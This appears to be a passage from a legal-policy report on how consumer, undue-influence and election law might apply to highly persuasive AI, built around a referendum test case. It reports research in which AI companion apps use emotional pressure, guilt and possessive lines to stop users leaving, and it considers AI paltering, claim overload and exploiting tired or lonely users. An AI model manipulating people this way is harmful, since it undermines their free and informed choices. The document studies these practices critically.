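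The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits selling methods that breach professional diligence and materially distort consumers' behaviour. A method materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make a choice they otherwise would not. Changing what someone buys is not enough, since successful advertising always does that.

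The directive treats a practice as misleading, even if every statement is correct, if the overall presentation deceives the average consumer. It also covers misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out information people need or provides it in an "unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner". Paltering about the credit card therefore breaks European law too. The wording may also cover some kinds of overload. If the AI mentioned the later interest rate as the thirty-first of forty claims, a court could find that it had hidden the rate despite stating it.

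A regulator could not assume that overload or clever framing is always unlawful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions, but it declined to treat a lender's framing of loans and insurance as unfair in all circumstances.

The directive separately bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a customer's freedom of choice. Courts look at timing, persistence, threatening language, and whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to affect the customer's judgement. A blacklist prohibits some tactics in every case, such as making customers think they cannot leave the premises until they sign, or telling them that the trader's livelihood is at risk unless they buy. Britain has kept very similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition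 and Consumers Act 2024, which also lets the competition regulator fine companies directly.

None of these rules covers the referendum, because they apply only to practices connected with selling or supplying products to consumers.

### AI companions that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps, which offer an AI as a friend or partner, use tactics that closely resemble the two on the blacklist. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation, with rates for individual apps ranging from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

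The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six responses. They could leave immediately by clicking a button. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye followed by one of the same responses, except that the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how much the company deserved to be sued.

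| The AI's response to a goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Deserves to be sued (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 17 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Pretending to grab the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 37 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 20 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 16 |
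| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 31 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other replies provoked. People who stayed were not enjoying themselves more. In another experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

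The reply that kept people in the conversation longest hardly bothered those who read about it. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore tend to pursue the possessive companions and miss the more effective reply.

American unfairness law is hard to apply to these tactics because an extra 82 seconds is a trivial injury that a user can avoid by pressing the button. Across a million goodbyes, however, the delay adds up to nearly 23,000 hours. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the delay led people to buy subscriptions or lose sleep. It could also allege deception if the AI had nothing more to say.

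European law is a better starting point because it already considers timing and emotional pressure. But the tactics it blacklists concern signing and buying, and its general rules require a "transactional decision". That phrase suggests a purchase, though regulators have gradually read it more broadly.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal expressly counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. An AI companion that manipulates someone into staying could then break the rules even if the person buys nothing.

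The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that similar wording already applies to online platforms, and that the new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. Ten deceptive designs would go on the blacklist, and the Commission could add others without new legislation. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. It is unclear how far the ban would apply to conversation, because a persuasive paragraph about interest rates may not count as part of an interface, as the position of a cancel button plainly does.

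The Commission is more lenient about features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch. The Commission rejected turning such features off by default, partly because this might disrupt business models. She worries that companies will use the switch as a defence against claims of manipulation. In the companion experiment, many users stayed despite having a prominent button for ending the conversation, which gives her concern some support.

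Critics also disagree about vulnerable customers. The proposal would recognise that vulnerability can come from a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair judgement, as well as from age or disability. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can alter anyone's response to commercial pressure, and ordinary loneliness may not be serious enough to meet the new wording.

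The proposal is not yet law. As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it, and its rules would apply a year after they entered into force. Children may get separate protection under the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. Companions and general chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency (Roeingh 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Neither proposal would restrict the AI that argues with adults about the referendum.

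### Why a policy gets more protection than a product

A campaign may usually use true statements to mislead voters about a law that affects everyone's taxes, but a bank may not mislead customers about a credit card that way. When the Supreme Court first protected advertising in 1976, it gave two reasons for still letting states punish misleading advertisements. Sellers know their own products, so they can check their claims more easily than political commentators can. Sellers also need to advertise to make a profit, so the fear of punishment is less likely to silence them.

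A third reason is the danger of "partisanship affecting the process at every level" if officials routinely decide what is true in public debate, a warning Varat quotes from the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone. Washington's highest court applied similar reasoning in 1998, after the state sought to fine opponents of a ballot measure on doctor-assisted dying for allegedly lying about its safeguards. Most of the justices agreed that the law the state relied on was unconstitutional, and three of them called it "patronizing and paternalistic" to shield voters from falsehoods that they could check against the text of the measure. A state that may not punish deliberate lies about a ballot measure can hardly punish statements that are true but misleading.

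The economist Ronald Coase attacked this division in 1974, in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*. He saw no fundamental difference between the two markets and thought the same considerations should apply to both. If officials are competent and honest enough to judge claims about toothpaste, they are also competent to judge claims about other subjects. The case for consumer protection is weaker than most people assume if officials lack that competence and honesty.

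Buyers may need less protection than voters. Someone choosing a credit card has money at stake and will see the bill. A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so each voter has little reason to spend time checking the campaign's claims. A disappointed voter cannot reverse the result, which also binds people who were not misled.

AI weakens the two reasons from 1976 as well. A campaign can now use AI to check its own claims quickly, and it has a motive to keep speaking in the last week before a vote. But quick checking mainly catches false statements. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that making AI more accurate can also make users trust it too readily. If so, users would be especially likely to believe a misleading statement from an AI with an excellent record of true ones.

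The conversations are also private, which makes half-truths told in them harder to correct. Varat thinks the case for punishing lies is strongest in fraud, partly because a swindler works on one victim at a time. Falsehoods told to a wide audience worry him less, because a group is better placed to expose them. The campaign in the test case talks to people one to one, as a swindler does, but it argues about public policy. If its AI told half-truths in half a million conversations, opponents might never learn what they were or who had heard them, and newspapers could not correct them as they would a misleading poster.

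Stone's worry about partisan officials remains valid despite all these objections, and it is greater for half-truths than for lies. An official can often check a false statistic against a published source. To rule that a true statistic misleads, the official also has to decide which other facts voters needed to hear. In a dispute over taxes, one side will think voters needed to hear who pays more, and the other will think they needed to hear what the money buys.

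## Coercion, undue influence and overpersuasion

American courts sometimes cancel an agreement even though nobody lied or made an unlawful threat to get it, usually on the ground of undue influence. Undue influence is pressure, or abuse of a relationship, that overrides a person's free choice, and it is the closest private law comes to a rule against excessive persuasion.

### The teacher who resigned

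In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a Californian elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He had just come home on bail and had not slept for 40 hours when the school superintendent and his principal arrived at his apartment. By his account, they said they wanted to help him and there was no time to see a lawyer. They told him the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once, but that if he resigned it would keep quiet and he could teach elsewhere. He signed a resignation. A month later the criminal charges were dismissed, and the district refused to take him back.

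In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, Fleming (1966) wrote for a California appeal court that the officials' threat to start dismissal proceedings was not coercion in the legal sense, because coercion required an unlawful threat and the officials had a duty to start those proceedings. It was not fraud either, because Odorizzi had not alleged that they knew they were saying anything false. But the court held that his allegations, if true, supported a claim of undue influence, which Fleming described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Earlier judges had called it overpersuasion.

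Undue influence usually combines a weakened person with excessive pressure, and most of the victims in earlier cases were old or ill. Fleming thought that strong enough pressure might be sufficient even if the person was not weakened. When someone of normal capacities meets extraordinary force, he wrote, "the match is equally out of balance". He admitted that courts had rarely undone a bargain won by persuasion without misrepresentation.

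That remark may be the nearest thing in American case law to a rule about superhuman persuasion, but Fleming's own definition limits it. A voter who follows the AI's claims and accepts them has had her judgement convinced, even if the AI argues far better than she can. A voter who loses track after the tenth claim and gives in has a better argument, but she would still have to distinguish herself from two buyers whom Fleming would not help: one who buys a dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and one who buys desert land after hearing in glowing terms that it will be the next Palm Springs. People who let others talk them into something against their better judgement generally have to live with it. AI's effect on opinion fades, but this would not show undue influence, because people also commonly have second thoughts after ordinary persuasion.

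Fleming listed seven signs that tend to accompany overpersuasion. A court may call the pressure excessive if several of them are present together.

| Sign | Odorizzi's account | The test case |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | Just after his arrest | No, the voter decides when to talk |
| An unusual place | His apartment | No, people often read campaign messages at home |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Yes | No |
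| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Dismissal and publicity | No, though the AI may mention when voting ends |
| Several persuaders against one person | Two officials | No, one AI |
| No outside advisers | None | Usually none |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | Yes | No |

The test case has one of the seven signs. A court might add a second, the use of several persuaders, by reasoning from its purpose. Several persuaders are presumably worse than one because one person can't answer them all, and an AI that makes dozens of claims in a conversation puts a voter in much the same position. Two signs would still be a weak case, especially when the voter can close the conversation.

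With a few changes to its behaviour, the AI would show more of the signs of overpersuasion. In a Michigan case from 1934, a property broker and four companions woke a landowner at one in the morning. The broker told her that a deal for an airport would collapse unless she signed his commission agreement immediately. The court refused to enforce the agreement. An AI that messaged voters at that hour on the eve of the referendum, and told them there was no time to ask anyone else, would show most of the same signs without saying anything false about the issue.

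The signs concern how the persuader behaves. Fleming illustrated this by describing how the district could have sought the resignation safely. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explained the law and the alternatives, told him he was free to consult a lawyer, and let him sleep on it. Odorizzi would have heard much the same information. This approach has a practical advantage over limiting an AI's persuasive power, because an investigator could look for the signs in a transcript without measuring how many people changed their minds.

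Wills are harder to challenge. The California Supreme Court held in *Estate of Welch* (1954) that general influence, "however strong and controlling", is not enough to overturn one. The pressure has to bear directly on the making of the will and amount to coercion. If a nephew spends ten years turning his aunt against the rest of the family but leaves her alone when she writes her will, a court would probably uphold it. If judges applied that rule to voting, an AI would be allowed to reshape a person's whole political outlook as long as it did not pressure her over the vote itself.

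### Lawyers and accountants

Courts decide undue influence cases after the event, based on the facts of each encounter. States sometimes also ban a kind of approach in advance.

In 1974 an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car accident at his post office. He found the 18-year-old driver in traction in hospital and offered to represent her for a third of whatever she recovered. Then he visited her injured passenger, also 18, uninvited and secretly recorded her saying "O.K." to a similar offer. Both women later tried to dismiss him, and he sued the driver for breach of contract. Ohio suspended him from practice.

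In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension of a lawyer who had solicited two injured women in person, without requiring proof that he had harmed either of them. The Court stressed that lawyers are trained to persuade and that an injured stranger is easy to sway. Two of its other reasons bear closely on AI. In-person solicitation often demands an immediate answer, which leaves nobody else a chance to advise the listener, so more speech is of little value as a remedy. It also usually has no witnesses, so a rule requiring proof of misconduct would be nearly impossible to enforce.

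A campaign's AI is, fairly literally, a trained persuader, and it too speaks to people in private. But voters in the test case have days or weeks to hear replies, and the system can record every conversation in full. A state worried about secrecy could ask for those records instead of banning the conversations.

The ruling also does not extend to political speech. On the same day, in *In re Primus*, the Court protected a civil liberties lawyer who had written to a woman offering free help with a lawsuit over her sterilisation. Because the lawyer acted for a political cause and not for a fee, the state had to prove actual wrongdoing. *Ohralik* could therefore support a ban on some AI sales approaches, but it gives a state little basis for restricting AI persuasion in the referendum.

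A state's power to ban personal solicitation may not reach most sales. Florida barred accountants from contacting potential clients uninvited, and Scott Fane, who had built a practice in New Jersey by telephoning small businesses, challenged the ban. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that Florida could not apply it to business clients. Fane's clients met him in their own offices at a time they chose. They could hang up on his first call, and they usually checked his references before hiring him. A state has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce that harm, but Florida produced no studies or anecdotes showing that such calls led to fraud or undue pressure.

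Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the lone dissenter, saw little difference between lawyers and accountants. She thought a lawyer's power over clients comes partly from his status as an expert, which lets him "overawe inexpert clients", and that accountants have that status too.

The AI that sells credit cards in variant (c) is at least as skilled as Ohralik but works in a setting like Fane's. Customers may also defer to it as an expert, as O'Connor feared. But they are at home and can stop replying, and the U.S. Supreme Court made the outcome depend on who the parties are and on the exact circumstances. The experiments on AI would prove that it is skilled at persuasion, but not that it harms customers. A state would have a better chance with a narrower rule, such as one barring AI systems from offering credit to people who had just mentioned losing a job or a spouse, because their situation is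 much closer to the one in the hospital room.

### Time to change one's mind

Rules on doorstep selling deal with pressure more simply, by letting buyers cancel. In America, a Federal Trade Commission rule from the 1970s gives buyers three business days to cancel most door-to-door sales of more than $25. Consumers in the European Union and Britain generally have 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from contracts made on the doorstep or at a distance, including online.

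In *Ohralik*, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned the thinking behind the American rule, quoting a consumer group's observation that shoppers normally decide when, where and how to enter the market, and that a doorstep seller takes this decision away from them.

A cooling-off period leaves the seller free to say anything lawful, and the buyer can cancel without proving that the pressure was excessive. It resembles Tarsney's test of whether people stand by a choice on reflection, except that the buyer applies the test to herself. The American rule would not cover the credit card, because it excludes sales made entirely online or by telephone. A European borrower would usually have 14 days to withdraw.

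How much a three-day right to cancel protects buyers from a very persuasive AI depends partly on how fast the persuasion fades. A substantial part of AI's effect on opinion can last a month, so many buyers may not return to their earlier view in time. Those who do still have to take the trouble to cancel.

### Whose belief is it?

Courts can reverse contracts and gifts fairly easily, but they have had much more difficulty with claims that a persuader has taken over a person's beliefs.

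*Allcard v. Skinner*, an English case from 1887, shows the older and safer approach. A woman joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it most of her property. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. After leaving, she sued to recover what remained. The judges accepted that nobody had deceived her or pressed her for money, but most thought the superior's authority over her created a presumption of undue influence, which the sisterhood could not rebut because she had taken no independent advice. She lost only because she had waited about six years to sue. The court assessed the gift without asking whether her faith had been genuine.

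Ninety years later, American parents asked courts to intervene over their children's religious belief itself. A San Francisco judge gave parents temporary legal control over five adult children who belonged to the Unification Church, the movement led by Sun Myung Moon. The parents wanted "deprogrammers" to talk them out of their faith. Experts for the parents testified that the church had used coercive persuasion, popularly called brainwashing, while experts for the members found them mentally healthy.

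Sims (1977) wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Katz v. Superior Court*, which overturned the orders for the two members who still objected. The court held that the state could not take away an adult's freedom in order to treat such a condition unless the person was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food and shelter. It also saw a constitutional problem, because a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion changed someone's life is already questioning the faith. Sims added that freedom of association would also protect members of a political group.

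The other three members had dropped their challenge while they were in their parents' custody. It is hard to know whether they had recovered their own judgement or had only been persuaded by a second group of people. Outside observers would be just as unsure about a voter who changed her mind after talking to one campaign's AI and changed it back after talking to the other's.

The California Supreme Court found a way to help some former believers in 1988. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, met two people at a San Francisco bus stop who invited him to dinner and denied any religious connection. That night he boarded a van to a remote camp, where lectures and group activities filled every day and someone accompanied him everywhere, even to the bathroom. On the twelfth day he learned that his hosts belonged to the Unification Church. He stayed, gave it $6,000 and joined. Tracy Leal, who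 was 19, had a similar experience and learned who her hosts were after 22 days. Deprogrammers hired by their parents later abducted Molko and Leal, who then left the church and sued it.

The church replied that Molko and Leal had known its identity before they joined, so its lies could not have caused their decision. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988) wrote for the majority that the case could go to trial. Molko and Leal would have to prove that the church had lied to get them into the camp, and that its methods had then left them unable to respond independently when they learned the truth. Even intense persuasion would not be enough on its own. A novice who knowingly enters a monastery has no claim, and the court refused to treat warnings of damnation as imprisonment. A political group that used deceit to lure people into coercive persuasion would face the same liability as a church.

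The American Psychological Association's brief in *Molko* called the claim of coercive persuasion a value judgement "in scientific garb", but the APA later withdrew the brief. Mosk noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing exists at all, and left the question for trial.

Justice Carl Anderson, dissenting in part, thought the evidence already showed that Molko was not a mindless convert, because he had threatened to hit a member who was following him and continued to doubt that Moon was the Messiah. Anderson also argued that the harm came from the conversion, which courts should not examine.

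The AI in the test case would meet neither of the majority's conditions, because it identifies itself and its sponsor at the start and has no control over the voter's surroundings. Hiding the sponsor, as in variant (b), would meet the deceit condition, but fifteen minutes of typing would still not be comparable to weeks at the camp. *Molko* does suggest that late disclosure may not cure an earlier lie, so a sponsor could not assume that it would be enough for the chatbot to name it after months of friendly conversation.

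The two Californian decisions can be reconciled. In *Katz*, parents wanted a court to declare that people who still believed did not really believe, whereas in *Molko*, former members were speaking about themselves and wanted compensation. Neither decision allows a judge to tell an adult that a belief she holds now is not her own.

### Proselytism in Greece, subjection in France

Greek law went further and criminalized some attempts to convert people. A law from the 1930s banned intruding on another person's religious beliefs by inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. Minos Kokkinakis and his wife, who were Jehovah's Witnesses, visited an Orthodox woman at home in 1986 and discussed religion with her. The trial court convicted both of them. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* records that the trial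 court held against them their use of "judicious, skilful explanations" to encourage her to change her beliefs.

The Greek ruling would have been an excellent precedent for a prosecutor who wanted to punish superhuman persuasion, but the European court ruled for Mr Kokkinakis in 1993 by six votes to three. According to The Independent's law report, a state may punish improper proselytism, but the Greek court had not found facts that showed any. The European judges' examples of improper methods included offers of material or social advantages, pressure on people in distress, violence and brainwashing, but not skill.

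*Larissis v. Greece* (1998) comes close to a controlled comparison. Three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert both airmen under their command and civilians. The European Court of Human Rights let Greece punish them for their approaches to the airmen, because a junior serviceman may find it hard to walk away from a superior or tell him to stop. It ruled against Greece over the civilians, finding no evidence of improper pressure on them, although one was in distress over the breakdown of her marriage. The outcomes differed because of the power the officers had over the airmen.

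A campaign group's AI has no such power over voters, but a government's might. If the ministry in variant (d) put its referendum arguments into the AI that people must use to claim unemployment benefit, a claimant might reasonably wonder whether arguing back or ending the conversation would affect her payments.

French criminal law comes closest to punishing control over someone's mind as such. Since 2001 it has been an offence to abuse the weakness of a vulnerable person, or of someone in a state of "psychological subjection", by leading them into an act or omission that seriously harms them. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to alter the person's judgement. In 2024 France added a separate offence of putting or keeping someone in that state, which applies if it seriously damages the person's health or leads to a seriously harmful act.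 Either offence carries a basic penalty of up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

"Techniques likely to alter judgement" is broad enough to include some uses of AI, and neither offence requires a lie. But both require serious harm, so they do not fit the test case. A prosecutor would have to argue that voting Yes, or No, had seriously harmed the voter, and a court could not agree without taking a side in the referendum. The offences would apply far more naturally to a chatbot that gradually convinced a sick user to give up treatment, provided that prosecutors could identify a person or company responsible.

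### What a long AI conversation could share with these cases

Five features recur, though seldom all at full strength.

| | Odorizzi | Ohralik's clients | Molko | The Greek airmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Under arrest, then sleepless | Injured and 18 | Unsure of his future, then exhausted | Junior in rank |
| Relationship | Employer | Slight | New friends | Superior officers |
| Urgency | Resign at once | Agree on the spot | A van leaving in minutes | Little sign of any |
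| Isolation | No lawyer or friend | Alone with the lawyer | A remote camp | A closed military hierarchy |
| Persuader's gain | A quick resignation | A third of the payout | $6,000 and a recruit | Converts to their faith |

A single conversation with a campaign's AI shows almost none of the signs of undue influence except the campaign's gain. Someone's relationship with an AI assistant or companion they have used every day for a year could show several.

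Vulnerability is probably the easiest to find. People tell chatbots about insomnia, debts and bereavements, sometimes in the middle of the night. A system that stores these details has the kind of information the superintendent had about Odorizzi, possibly for millions of people. If its developer trained it to get agreement, it might learn that tired users agree sooner, even if nobody told it to look for them. The EU's AI Act has a separate rule on exploiting certain vulnerabilities.

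A relationship of trust can also develop. California law defines undue influence partly as the misuse of confidence, or of "real or apparent authority", to gain an unfair advantage. Courts do not presume such confidence between employer and employee, and they would probably not presume it between a company and everyone who uses its app. But a lonely user who consults the same AI companion about every decision may depend on it about as much as Miss Allcard depended on her superior. Such trust can form even when it is undeserved, since many people in the study by Jones and colleagues followed an adviser that was always wrong.

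De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps already create mild urgency when users try to leave. Isolation is less likely, because the phone that connects a user to an AI also connects her to friends, newspapers and rival AI systems. To become isolated, she would have to stop consulting them, either by her own choice or because the AI discouraged her, perhaps by disparaging her friends' advice. A court would find it much easier to condemn isolation that the AI had encouraged.

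There is little evidence yet that talking with an AI over a long period gives it this kind of influence over people's politics. Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot and found little effect, though the chatbot rarely discussed the subject and was not meant to make anyone depend on it.

Judged by the features in the table, a superhumanly persuasive campaign AI looks less troubling than a mediocre persuader in a companion app. If the developer in variant (e) lets its assistant use a trusting relationship to push people towards a decision, it therefore faces more legal risk under these doctrines than the campaign does. Merely leaning one way in answers to ordinary questions would probably not be enough to create that risk.

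### What a court can give back

In private law, the remedy for undue influence is simple because a court can reverse the transaction. Odorizzi asked to cancel his resignation, and Molko wanted his $6,000 back. If a court sets aside a will, the property passes under an earlier will or the ordinary rules of inheritance. Even the AI in the test case could bring about a reversible transaction if it pressed an exhausted supporter for a donation at midnight.

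A court cannot undo a change of opinion by ordering something returned. The only way to restore the old opinion is to persuade the person again, which is what deprogrammers tried to do, and the *Katz* court would not let the state force that on a competent adult. A voter can choose to hear the other side, and a good rebuttal may change her mind back, but a judge cannot order her to be convinced. Damages are just as hard to award, since she has lost no money and her vote cannot lawfully be sold.

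Once she has voted, the secret ballot prevents anyone from finding her paper and removing it from the count. Her own testimony would be weak evidence, because she can't prove how she voted and, if her side lost, she has a reason to say that the AI misled her. In an extreme case a court might annul the whole referendum, but that would also cancel the votes of everyone who never spoke to the AI, and the campaign could offer the same conversations before the rerun. Election law has its own offence of undue influence and also protects zones around polling places, but both rules deal mainly with threats and pressure on voters.

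Any cooling-off period for voters would therefore have to come before polling day. A legislature could require campaign AI to stop talking to voters a week before the vote, which would give opponents time to answer and voters time to reconsider. In the United States, such a rule would face strict scrutiny because it would silence truthful political speech in the week when voters are paying most attention. A gentler rule could follow Fleming's account of how the school district should have behaved. The AI could keep talking until the end of the campaign, but it would have to tell each voter that there is no need to decide today and that asking someone else would be sensible.

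## Election law: money, sources, lies and pressure

Legislatures have written many rules to protect votes, but hardly any depend on how persuasive a campaign is. Some apply because a campaign spends money or gets it from abroad, and others because it hides who is paying, lies, or puts pressure on voters. The United States has never held a national referendum, so the American version of the test case is a state ballot measure, such as a proposal to raise a tax.

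### Money

In 1974 Congress limited what people could give to candidates for federal office and what anyone could spend on campaigning for or against them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions and struck down the limits on spending. One spending limit barred people outside the campaigns from spending more than $1,000 a year for or against a particular candidate, which made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement about the candidate in a major newspaper.

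The Court reasoned that almost every way of reaching the public costs money, so a limit on spending reduces the number of issues people can discuss, the depth of the discussion and the size of the audience. It treated gifts to candidates differently because they mainly signal support and may buy favours in return. The government also argued that its limits would give citizens more equal influence over elections, but the Court called the idea of restricting some voices to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

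Campaigns over ballot measures have even more freedom, because there is no candidate to corrupt. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending on referendums that did not materially affect their business. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the fact that "advocacy may persuade the electorate is hardly a reason to suppress it". Three years later the Court struck down a $250 limit on gifts to ballot measure campaigns in Berkeley, California.

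Powell said in *Bellotti* that the Court would have considered evidence that corporate advocacy "threatened imminently to undermine democratic processes", but Massachusetts had not shown that companies had much influence on its referendums, let alone an overwhelming one. A state facing the test case could try to produce such evidence, since the AI's influence is large and measurable. It is less likely to succeed since *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm’n* (2010), which freed companies and unions to spend as much as they like on their own campaigning. The majority rejected the argument that great wealth distorts debate when it doesn't reflect public support for the spender's ideas. It also read *Bellotti* as resting on a general principle that government may not ban corporations from speaking, which leaves less room for an exception based on evidence.

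The same opinion quoted an earlier warning that equalising campaigns requires officials to decide "which strengths should be permitted to contribute to the outcome of an election". That warning concerned candidates' personal fortunes, but having the best AI is also a strength. The Supreme Court added that anyone who spends money to persuade voters assumes that the people have the ultimate influence. The campaign in the test case assumes this too, since it would have no reason to talk to voters if somebody else decided the result.

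In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now recognises only one legitimate reason to restrict campaign finance, preventing corruption or the appearance of it, and only the exchange of money for official acts counts as corruption. The limits on individuals' gifts to candidates survive, according to *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington. None of this helps a state that wants to limit the AI campaign, because persuading voters is not an exchange of money for official acts.

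These cases also complicate two remedies that would leave both campaigns free to argue. One is for the state to pay for the weaker side's AI. Arizona had a similar scheme, which gave publicly funded candidates more money when their opponents spent more, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). A subsidy that grew with the rival AI's success would probably fail for the same reason, so a fixed grant to each side would be safer. The other remedy is to invite every voter who talks to one AI to talk to its rival. The Court has held that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A state could therefore send the invitation itself, but it probably couldn't make the first campaign's AI deliver it.

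### When persuading a voter costs almost nothing

In *Buckley*, the US Supreme Court assumed that speech is expensive, but AI makes at least the arguing very cheap. If the computing for one conversation costs 4p, half a million conversations would cost £20,000. The 4p figure is a rough guess that leaves out the cost of building the system.

Britain caps referendum spending, so its rules show how cheap persuasion would affect a cap. The table uses the limits from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, when about 46.5 million people could vote. Its last column assumes that a conversation costs £5 once the campaign has paid to find a voter willing to talk.

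| Type of campaigner in 2016 | Most it could spend | Conversations at 4p | Conversations at £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to register | £10,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 |
| Registered | £700,000 | 17.5 million | 140,000 |
| Official lead campaign for one side | £7 million | 175 million | 1.4 million |

At 4p a conversation, a group too small to register could hold a quarter of a million conversations, and a lead campaign could talk to every voter more than three times. At £5, the caps would start to limit campaigns again. An outside campaign today would probably pay closer to £5 than 4p. Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $74 per vote gained implies that each conversation cost at least a few dollars, presumably almost all for recruitment.

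A spending cap would restrain a campaign that has to buy attention much more than one that already has an audience. A popular broadcaster or messaging company could invite millions of people to talk to a persuasive AI at little extra cost. The developer of a widely used assistant wouldn't need to invite them because they already use it, and nobody has settled whether a slant in the assistant's answers would count as a campaign contribution.

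Spending limits would be hard to defend under *Buckley* even if AI made campaigning cheap. The Court objected that such limits reduce the depth of discussion and the size of the audience. An American state might argue that a campaign using cheap AI could obey a limit and still argue with everyone at length, but a limit that barely affects campaigning is hard to justify. A limit low enough to cut the number of conversations would again reduce depth and audience. Capping the conversations directly would be even harder to defend, because the Court also objected that the spending limits in *Buckley* imposed "direct quantity restrictions" on political communication.

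Cheap AI also weakens the equality argument for limiting campaign spending, at least if everyone has access to it. A small charity that could never afford television advertising may be able to pay for as many AI conversations as a billionaire's campaign. The charity would still be at a disadvantage if the best models were expensive or their owners refused to serve it, but a spending limit would not correct either problem.

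### Foreign money

Federal law bars foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, from spending any money to influence American elections or giving any to campaigns. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer on a temporary visa, wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban. Brett Kavanaugh, then a lower-court judge, wrote that the country may exclude foreign citizens from the activities of democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without giving reasons.

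Kavanaugh read the ban as covering support for or opposition to candidates, and said it leaves foreigners free to argue about issues. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has concluded that the ban does not cover ballot measures. In 2021 it dismissed a complaint about an Australian mining company's alleged role in a campaign against a Montana mining initiative. Some states have their own rules. In 2024, for example, Ohio banned foreign money from ballot measure campaigns.

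Where such a ban applies, the same conversation may be lawful or criminal depending on who pays for it. The campaign in the test case doesn't violate the ban if its sponsor is American. In variant (b), where the sponsor is hidden, voters and investigators can't easily tell whether the money is foreign.

A campaign that rents an AI model from a foreign company at the normal price is usually just making a purchase. But FEC rules bar foreign nationals from taking part in a campaign's spending decisions. Even if a foreign-built model chose every argument in every conversation, the rule would probably apply only if people at the company were directing the model, because software isn't a foreign national.

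### Naming the sponsor

American courts treat disclosure rules more leniently than spending limits, because disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking. *Citizens United* upheld sponsor disclosure by eight votes to one. So a state could probably require the notice that opens each conversation in the test case, or at least the part that names the sponsor.

Anonymous speakers have some protection too. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax on the ballot. Some were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. The hidden sponsor in variant (b) might rely on this decision, since both cases involve a ballot measure. But the state has a stronger interest in telling voters who paid for half a million conversations than in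 identifying a parent with some leaflets.

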